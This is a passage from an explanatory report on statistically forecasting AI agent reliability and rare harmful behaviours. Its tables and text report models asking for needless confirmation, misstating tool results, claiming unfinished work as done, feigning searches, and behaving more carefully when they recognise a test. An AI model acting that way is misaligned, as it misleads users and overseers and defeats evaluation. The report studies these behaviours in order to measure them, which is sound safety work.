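Here, s sets the time scale, and κ shows whether the failure rate appears to fall (κ below 1), stay constant (κ = 1) or rise (κ above 1) during a task. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With κ = 0.7, the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, which is within METR's range. The agent also completes 32 percent of tasks twice as long as its 50 percent horizon, compared with 25 percent if the failure rate were constant.

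A constant failure rate per step still fits some other data well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs on several kinds of task at different lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant rate fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the rest, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. The rate of decline depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model, so a half-life measured on one kind of task may not apply to another.

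### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

METR's curve averages over tasks as well as runs, so it is hard to tell from the curve how much runs of the same task vary. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 percent of its runs on ten one-hour tasks. It might solve every task in half of its runs, or it might always solve five of them and never the other five. Both cases give the same time horizon, but in the first, each new run has an even chance of success, while in the second, one run of each task is enough to predict how all later runs will end.

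Differences between tasks can also make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose half of all tasks are hard and have a half-life of 20 minutes, while the rest are easy and have a half-life of 180 minutes. The average success rate is 46 percent on one-hour tasks and 32 percent on two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 46 percent success after one hour would give only 21 percent after two. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. Ord warned of this effect in a 2025 footnote.

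Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves how little the curve can show. METR fits the function

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls. The 80 percent horizon is then 4^(1/β) times shorter than the 50 percent one. If the ratio is four or more, so that β is at most 1, the same curve could come from tasks that all have constant failure rates, or even from tasks in which the rate rises. METR's range of four to six therefore does not establish that agents become less likely to fail as they work. In Zhao's own fits to METR's data, GPT-5 has a ratio of only about 3.5, which in his model implies a rising rate, though he reports no margin of error for it.

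Nguyen and Fithian, as reported by Zhao, found that when METR ran the same agent on the same task several times, all the runs had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent draws from the fitted curve, this would have happened in about 60 percent. Much of the apparent randomness therefore comes from not knowing how hard a particular task is for the agent. This uncertainty especially affects the 80 percent horizon. Zhao reports that in an analysis by Moss, the horizon for a task of typical difficulty differed by about a factor of ten from the horizon averaged over all tasks.

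Zhao uses repeated runs to test how the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed about as often as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the rate falls during a task, the two-hour attempt should succeed more often than that, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in its first, and if the rate rises, it should succeed less often.

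None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, pairs of runs from different batches suggested that the rate rises at least part of the time. Results were less consistent for the ten models in the newer data with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes. The main analysis suggested the same pattern for nine of them, but for none when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured with human testers rather than estimated.

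These conclusions depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. A rising rate could mean that errors compound. It could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their length in human hours suggests. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. (AI assistants did much of the mathematical work for the paper, and Zhao checked it.)

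### Splitting error into bias and variance

A forecaster may also want to know whether a model that fails a task will fail it in the same way next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard formula from statistics to measure this:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake in every run and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

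The simplest case is a question that the model passes with probability p. Score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average score is p and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Error incoherence is therefore

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single pass-or-fail question, error incoherence equals the success rate. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has an error incoherence of 0.9999, and a model that almost always fails has one close to 0.

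Hägele and colleagues calculate error incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. On pass-or-fail questions, this is the average success rate, weighted toward questions with more failures. Of the two agents with a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks, the one that solves every task half the time therefore has an error incoherence of 0.5, while the one that always solves the same five tasks and never the others has an error incoherence of 0.

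The result for pass-or-fail questions applies exactly to one of the paper's measures. In SWE-bench, agents write code to fix real software faults, and the code has to pass several automatic tests. Hägele and colleagues score each test separately, so a test's error incoherence is its pass rate.

For multiple-choice questions, they use two other versions of the formula. One uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct answer. The other, which they use for their main results, replaces squared differences with KL divergence and averages the logarithms of the probabilities. The table shows what each version gives for a single question if the model commits to one option in every run:

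| Success rate | Pass or fail | Brier score, wrong answers spread evenly over three options | KL divergence, one wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 | almost 1 |

The Brier version gives a higher value than the success rate here because the wrong answers disagree with each other. The KL version would involve infinite values if a model put no probability on the right answer, so the researchers add 10⁻¹² to each probability. They also asked the commercial models to state a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 40 percent in every run then has an error incoherence of 0, because nothing varies between runs. All these versions measure consistency, but their values aren't interchangeable.

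### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. Besides SWE-bench, they used the science questions of GPQA, 5,700 questions from MMLU, and questionnaires about safety, with questions such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from running each of ten prompts, which had different worked examples, three times, so the variance includes the effects of both changing the prompt and random sampling.

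The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned on average and calculated error incoherence for each group. Incoherence rose with reasoning length for all the models and kinds of task they measured. It also rose on SWE-bench when they measured length by the agent's actions instead of its tokens. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers in almost every new run when asked a question about being disconnected, but the researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable.

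Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link. Under the pass-or-fail formula, more mistakes alone are not enough to raise error incoherence, although some critics consider the result obvious because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. If a question becomes harder and its success rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, its error incoherence falls too. For a group of questions, error incoherence depends on how the failures are distributed. An easy group might contain 95 questions that the model always gets right and five that it always gets wrong, perhaps because the answer key is faulty. Its error incoherence is 0. A hard group in which the model gets each question right 40 percent of the time has an error incoherence of 0.4.

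To control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's answers at the median reasoning length. Average accuracy was similar in both halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. This can happen if, for instance, the model always solves one question and never another when its reasoning is short, but solves each half the time when its reasoning is long. Knowing the question would then help a forecaster less in predicting the outcome of long runs.

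The comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Critics point out that some questions may have plausible long arguments for several answers but a plausible short argument for only one. The link would then come from the questions, not the models. A model may also reason for longer because it was already likely to give either of two answers.

Setting the amount of reasoning in advance gives better evidence about whether longer reasoning causes incoherence, and here the relationship reversed. On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence, except for Sonnet 4. The researchers think larger budgets may help models correct errors, but they couldn't confirm this. The number of times Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" had no clear relation to error incoherence on GPQA and a positive one on MMLU. An unusually long run is a sign that the answer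 may be harder to predict, but cutting the reasoning short wouldn't necessarily make it more predictable.

### Model size and repeated attempts

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, while Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest questions. Overall, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

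Error incoherence on hard questions can rise because models have improved. If a small model never solves a problem and a larger one solves it in half its runs, error incoherence on a pass-or-fail measure rises from 0 to 0.5. The larger model is more useful, but its next result is harder to predict. If a still larger model solved the problem every time, there would be no error to divide up.

The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right goal before learning to pursue it reliably. These networks used greedy decoding, and the variance was measured across runs with different starting points, so the experiment doesn't show how much repeated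 runs from the same starting point would differ.

Averaging several answers makes results more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in a group, as expected for independent answers, and bias did not change. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error incoherence is 0.75 for single answers. Averaging ten answers lowers the variance to 0.03 and error incoherence to 0.23. Averaging works for questions, but an agent that sends emails or changes a database usually can't try ten times and average the results.

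### What error incoherence leaves out

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that is due to variance between separate runs. This differs from the everyday meaning of incoherence, which is contradicting oneself or having no clear aim. Because error incoherence describes only the errors, it is 0 for a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer and can be close to 1 for a model that almost never fails. The paper also includes a small survey about the everyday meaning, in which people ranked animals, machines, humans and institutions by how well a single set of goals explains their behaviour. They considered the more intelligent ones less coherent, but their rankings don't measure the share of error due to variance.

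Critics objected that the first version of *The Hot Mess of AI* blurred this distinction and overstated the effect of model size. The conference abstract still says that models themselves become more "incoherent" as they reason for longer. The later version uses "error-incoherence" instead, and in a revised blog post Hägele and colleagues stress that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. They now say that error-incoherence has an inconsistent relationship with intelligence, and that its link with longer tasks is their most robust finding.

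Hägele and colleagues still regard the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. The evidence is indirect, because calculating bias requires a known correct answer and the method therefore cannot easily measure hidden or open-ended goals. The researchers also warn that developers could train a model to consistently pursue a badly chosen goal.

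## Estimating how often a behaviour will occur

A developer who wants to know how often an agent fails has to estimate the rate from a limited number of runs. Ordinary statistical methods work if the agent fails in many of those runs. Estimating the rate is much harder if the agent fails once in a million uses, because testers may never see a failure and users will send prompts that no tester has tried.

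### How many runs are enough

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs of a prompt, and a tester makes n independent runs. The share that the tester observes typically differs from p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 runs and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With enough runs, about 95 percent of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. A tester who wants a margin of m therefore needs about

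n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

runs. At a rate of 50 percent, a margin of 5 points takes 385 runs and a margin of 1 point takes 9,604. For the toy customer-service agent, which refuses about one customer in 50, a margin of 1 point takes about 750 runs. That still leaves a range of 1 to 3 percent, so the company could be refusing three times as many customers at one end of the range as at the other.

The standard error formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester runs ten prompts 100 times each, and each prompt either always succeeds or always fails, the 1,000 runs contain only ten independent results. At an average success rate of 50 percent, the standard error of the estimated rate for prompts of that kind is then 16 percentage points instead of 1.6.

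Evaluators often run long agent tasks only a few times. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which an agent has to carry out a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

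It is tempting to conclude that the newer version is twice as reliable. The uncertainty is easier to see with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of experiments. The exact method for small samples gives these intervals:

| Version | Completed runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
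| Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap from 26 to 65 percent, which doesn't prove that the two rates are equal. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 combined runs succeeded, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes 37 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 30 and 60 percent, the institute would need about 42 runs of each version.

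Ten runs were still enough to show that the earlier version could carry out the whole attack. One completed run would have been sufficient, and it completed three. The institute also counted the steps completed in each run, which gives more information than a pass or fail. The earlier version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate can look excellent or poor depending on how many runs have to succeed. If a model succeeds with probability p in each independent run of a task, then

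P(at least one success in k runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success in all k runs) = p^k.

Researchers often write these as pass@k and pass^k. For eight runs they give:

| Success rate per run | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 0.007% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |

The first measure suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, or an attacker who needs to break in only once. The second suits a company whose agent handles eight refunds in a row without supervision. If the agent handles each refund correctly 90 percent of the time, the company should expect at least one mistake in more than half of such batches.

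Uncertainty about p makes both measures uncertain. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the confidence interval for p runs from 7 to 65 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five new runs could be from 29 to more than 99 percent.

The formulas also need the rate for one task, not an average over many. If an agent always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth, it succeeds in all eight runs on 90 percent of tasks, not the 43 percent calculated from the average rate (0.9^8).

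### When testing finds no failures

If a behaviour has probability p, the probability of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 percent and n = 1,000, this is about 5 percent. A tester who sees no case in 1,000 runs can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. The 95 percent upper limit after n runs without a case is roughly 3/n.

A rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 cases in a million uses. Even a rate of one in a million gives a 63 percent chance of at least one case in a million uses, and a 95 percent chance in three million. A tester would need three million runs without a case to rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence. The tester would need about 100 cases, and so about 100 million runs, to measure the rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value.

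Researchers do find such failures when they sample enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

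Another language model classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and such classifications are sometimes wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100,000, nearly 10 percent of sets of 10,000 harmless answers would contain a false alarm. The lower of these percentages are therefore less certain than the higher ones.

### Extrapolating from test prompts to deployment

Users send many different prompts, and most of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces a given behaviour in a single run. A test in which every run passes can still yield elicitation probabilities of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The pattern of these probabilities suggests the highest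 probability to expect among many more prompts.

The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record the share S of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
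4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability by p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a distribution approach one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which ln S is approximately linear in the score far out in the tail.

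In terms of the original probabilities, the line means that ln(1/p) for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The logarithm has halved, so the forecast keeps halving it:

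| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5.6 (forecast) |

No test prompt produced the behaviour anywhere near regularly, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that produces it about a fifth of the time.

Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast the highest elicitation probability, the share of prompts above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one case when each prompt runs once. That last quantity is

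1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A behaviour can be likely to occur at least once across many prompts even if no single prompt is likely to elicit it. If each of a thousand prompts independently has a 0.1 percent chance of eliciting the behaviour, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

In the main experiments, simulated users tried to obtain dangerous information from Claude models. The test sets contained 100 to 1,000 prompts, and the forecasts covered up to 90,000 prompts, or 500,000 for the chance of at least one case. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of only the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was off by a factor of ten:

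| Quantity | Fit to the extreme tail | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| At least one case (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 percent were typically off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and the tail fit produced them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit.

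Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. An answer that gives the same information in other words would not count. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and counted any that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 on average, and 75 percent of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50 percent.

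The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, where each "prompt" was a set of standing instructions for the model. It was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. On those questions, the method was off by 14 points and the log-normal fit by 18.

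Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the extreme tail. With so few points, one unusual prompt can tilt the fitted line. The researchers give no margins of error for their forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, because measuring the true answer at larger scales would cost too much.

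Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without fitting a tail. If a share F of test prompts have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. This matched their data well, but the data consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, which they split at random into test and deployment sets. Almost every "new" prompt therefore had rewordings of the same request in the test set. Prompts after a real release may not resemble the test prompts so closely.

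### Outputs too rare to sample

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of runs for a single prompt. Importance sampling can take far fewer. A tester samples from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The sum covers k sampled texts. For each text x, p(x) is its probability under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 if the text shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Both probabilities are easy to compute.

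Suppose only one text shows the behaviour, with a probability of 0.0001 under the original model and 0.5 under the altered one. Each time it appears in a sample from the altered model, it counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a case. In 1,000 samples it appears about 500 times, for a total of about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3 percent of that value. A thousand samples from the original model would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no case.

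The ratio p(x)/q(x) varies from text to text. If the altered model rarely produces some harmful text that the original does produce, most estimates are too low and an occasional one is far too high. Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a steering vector to its activations, a method researchers also use to push a run towards a chosen answer. To keep the two models similar, they can blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings.

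Their estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many. This check covers only probabilities that plain sampling can measure, and the researchers left out prompts for which sampling found no harmful answer. They also report much smaller probabilities, such as an estimated 5 in a trillion chance that the model Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings of that request, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. Only the second figure is easy to check by sampling. The method also requires the model's weights.

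Other methods divide a rare event into stages, each fairly common among samples that reached the one before. If a tenth of samples reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, one in a million reaches the sixth. A program keeps the samples that have come closest to the event, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process at the next stage. Multiplying the shares that reach each stage gives the probability of the event.

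*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to unfinished texts, copying the promising ones and dividing their statistical weight among the copies. In one test, direct sampling put the probability of the event at about 9 in 100,000. The method's estimates differed from that figure by 11 to 45 percent, depending on the settings, but the reported margin of error was usually larger than the estimate itself. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman and colleagues instead sample whole completions from a distribution tilted towards the rare property. According to Angell and colleagues, the experiments in that paper measured readability in a model trained on simple stories, so they don't show how well the approach works for harmful behaviour.

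Estimating in stages also lets researchers study a commercial model through its answers alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that cause extremely long answers and, on open models, heavy repetition. They tested ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. To define the distribution of prompts exactly, they generated random numbers and used a second model to convert them into strings of tokens. The results differed substantially depending on the second model, so they warn against reading them as rates in real use. Researchers can use the method to compare how prone two models are to extremely long or repetitive answers on the same artificial prompts.

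The rarest events in this research are single tokens. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a model given random prompts would output a chosen token under greedy decoding. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates with 4.3 billion runs of three tiny models, then tested estimation methods limited to 65,536 model calls each.

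Some of the methods use importance sampling to search for prompts that trigger the token. Others extrapolate from the model's activations without searching for such a prompt. The main one splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, so that 65,536 activations yield 4.3 billion combinations. The resulting estimate would be accurate if the two parts varied independently, but they may not.

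Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling tended to do better. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the methods and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no prompt that triggered them. The earlier comparison hid this problem because it adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

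Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that works through activations in stages. Its estimates were more scattered than those from recombined activations, but they were centred closer to the true values. The estimates from recombined activations were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p by

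p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The scoring rule penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets only 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. The recombination method beats the staged one under this rule because it tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, the staged method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. A safety team might prefer overestimates, but a team that has to investigate every alarm might not. All of these results concern one token from models with at most four layers, a much simpler task than estimating how often a commercial assistant will mislead someone.

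### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI tested a more direct approach for behaviours that are common enough to count. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Other models checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour was the forecast for its rate after release.

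For GPT-5.4, the researchers replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 and later compared the forecasts with real use. They had revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
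| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Assisting violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

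The first three forecasts were very good, including the first, which predicted a threefold increase, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The behaviours range from a few to hundreds of cases per 100,000 replies, so expecting common problems to stay common would also produce a high correlation.

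Williams and colleagues tested that simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. Replaying conversations did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It came closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so the method is most useful as a warning that one of them might. Over several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the larger changes.

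Developers also test new models on difficult prompts that caused trouble in the past. On the behaviours that both methods cover, replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of larger changes 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts. Prompts chosen because they cause failures can show that a failure is possible, but they reveal little about how often ordinary users will encounter it.

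Replays can also uncover problems that nobody was looking for. The calculator trick first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in a retrospective test, an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. With the roughly 700,000 conversations examined for GPT-5.4, the researchers could expect to reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays.

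Because outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's private records, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

### What makes a forecast fail

A measured rate applies to the prompts, tools, users and model version it was measured with, and any of these can change. In the OpenAI study, the largest errors came from the test environment. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use, even though the model and the prompts were the same. They suspect that the replays used different software to generate replies. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

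Tools make such a copy difficult. An agent may read files, query databases and send requests over a network, and the results depend on the state of those systems at the time. Letting an untested model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. For programming tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. A third model tried to tell real and simulated runs apart. At first, it picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6 percent of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

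The way people use a model also changes. The rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. New features attract new requests, and people who want to misuse a model adjust their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under such shifts. Replaying recent conversations helps with gradual change, but those conversations contain few examples of tasks that became possible only with the new model.

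Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model is more careful during tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low, and more test runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of real conversations. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent in real use.

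Every measure of test recognition for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its value for real use. This is good evidence that replays avoid the most obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. But a model could still notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reveal less of their reasoning.

### Regular averages and surprising behaviours

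*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) points out that a large model's specific abilities and outputs are much harder to predict than its average loss, which measures how poorly it predicts each token in a broad collection of text. Loss falls along smooth curves, called scaling laws, as developers use more data and computation, so they can forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones.

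An average over billions of tokens is regular because most of its fluctuations cancel out, but it can hide a large change in one behaviour. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in every million, and the model's probability for that token rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000. The behaviour becomes a thousand times as likely and the surprise at that token falls by about 10 bits, but the average loss falls by only 0.00001 bits, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

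Benchmark scores behave similarly. If a model gets half the questions right on a benchmark of 1,000 independent questions, its score has a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points, however uncertain each answer is. A forecaster may predict the next model's score well from earlier scores without knowing which questions that model will get right.

As of 2026, developers can measure and forecast the rates of some behaviours. The OpenAI forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate for behaviours that occurred at least a few times per 100,000 replies. But the forecast for the calculator trick, a known and fairly common behaviour, was off by a factor of 21, and nobody has checked forecasts for the rarest behaviours against real use.

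Trends in ability can also break. The Decoder (2026) reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 departed sharply from the earlier trend in the agency's cyber tests, which makes it uncertain whether reliable forecasts are possible. Part of such a jump can come from how a test counts success, because small gains per step compound over a long task. With 32 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 98 percent raises the share of completed runs from 3 to 52 percent.
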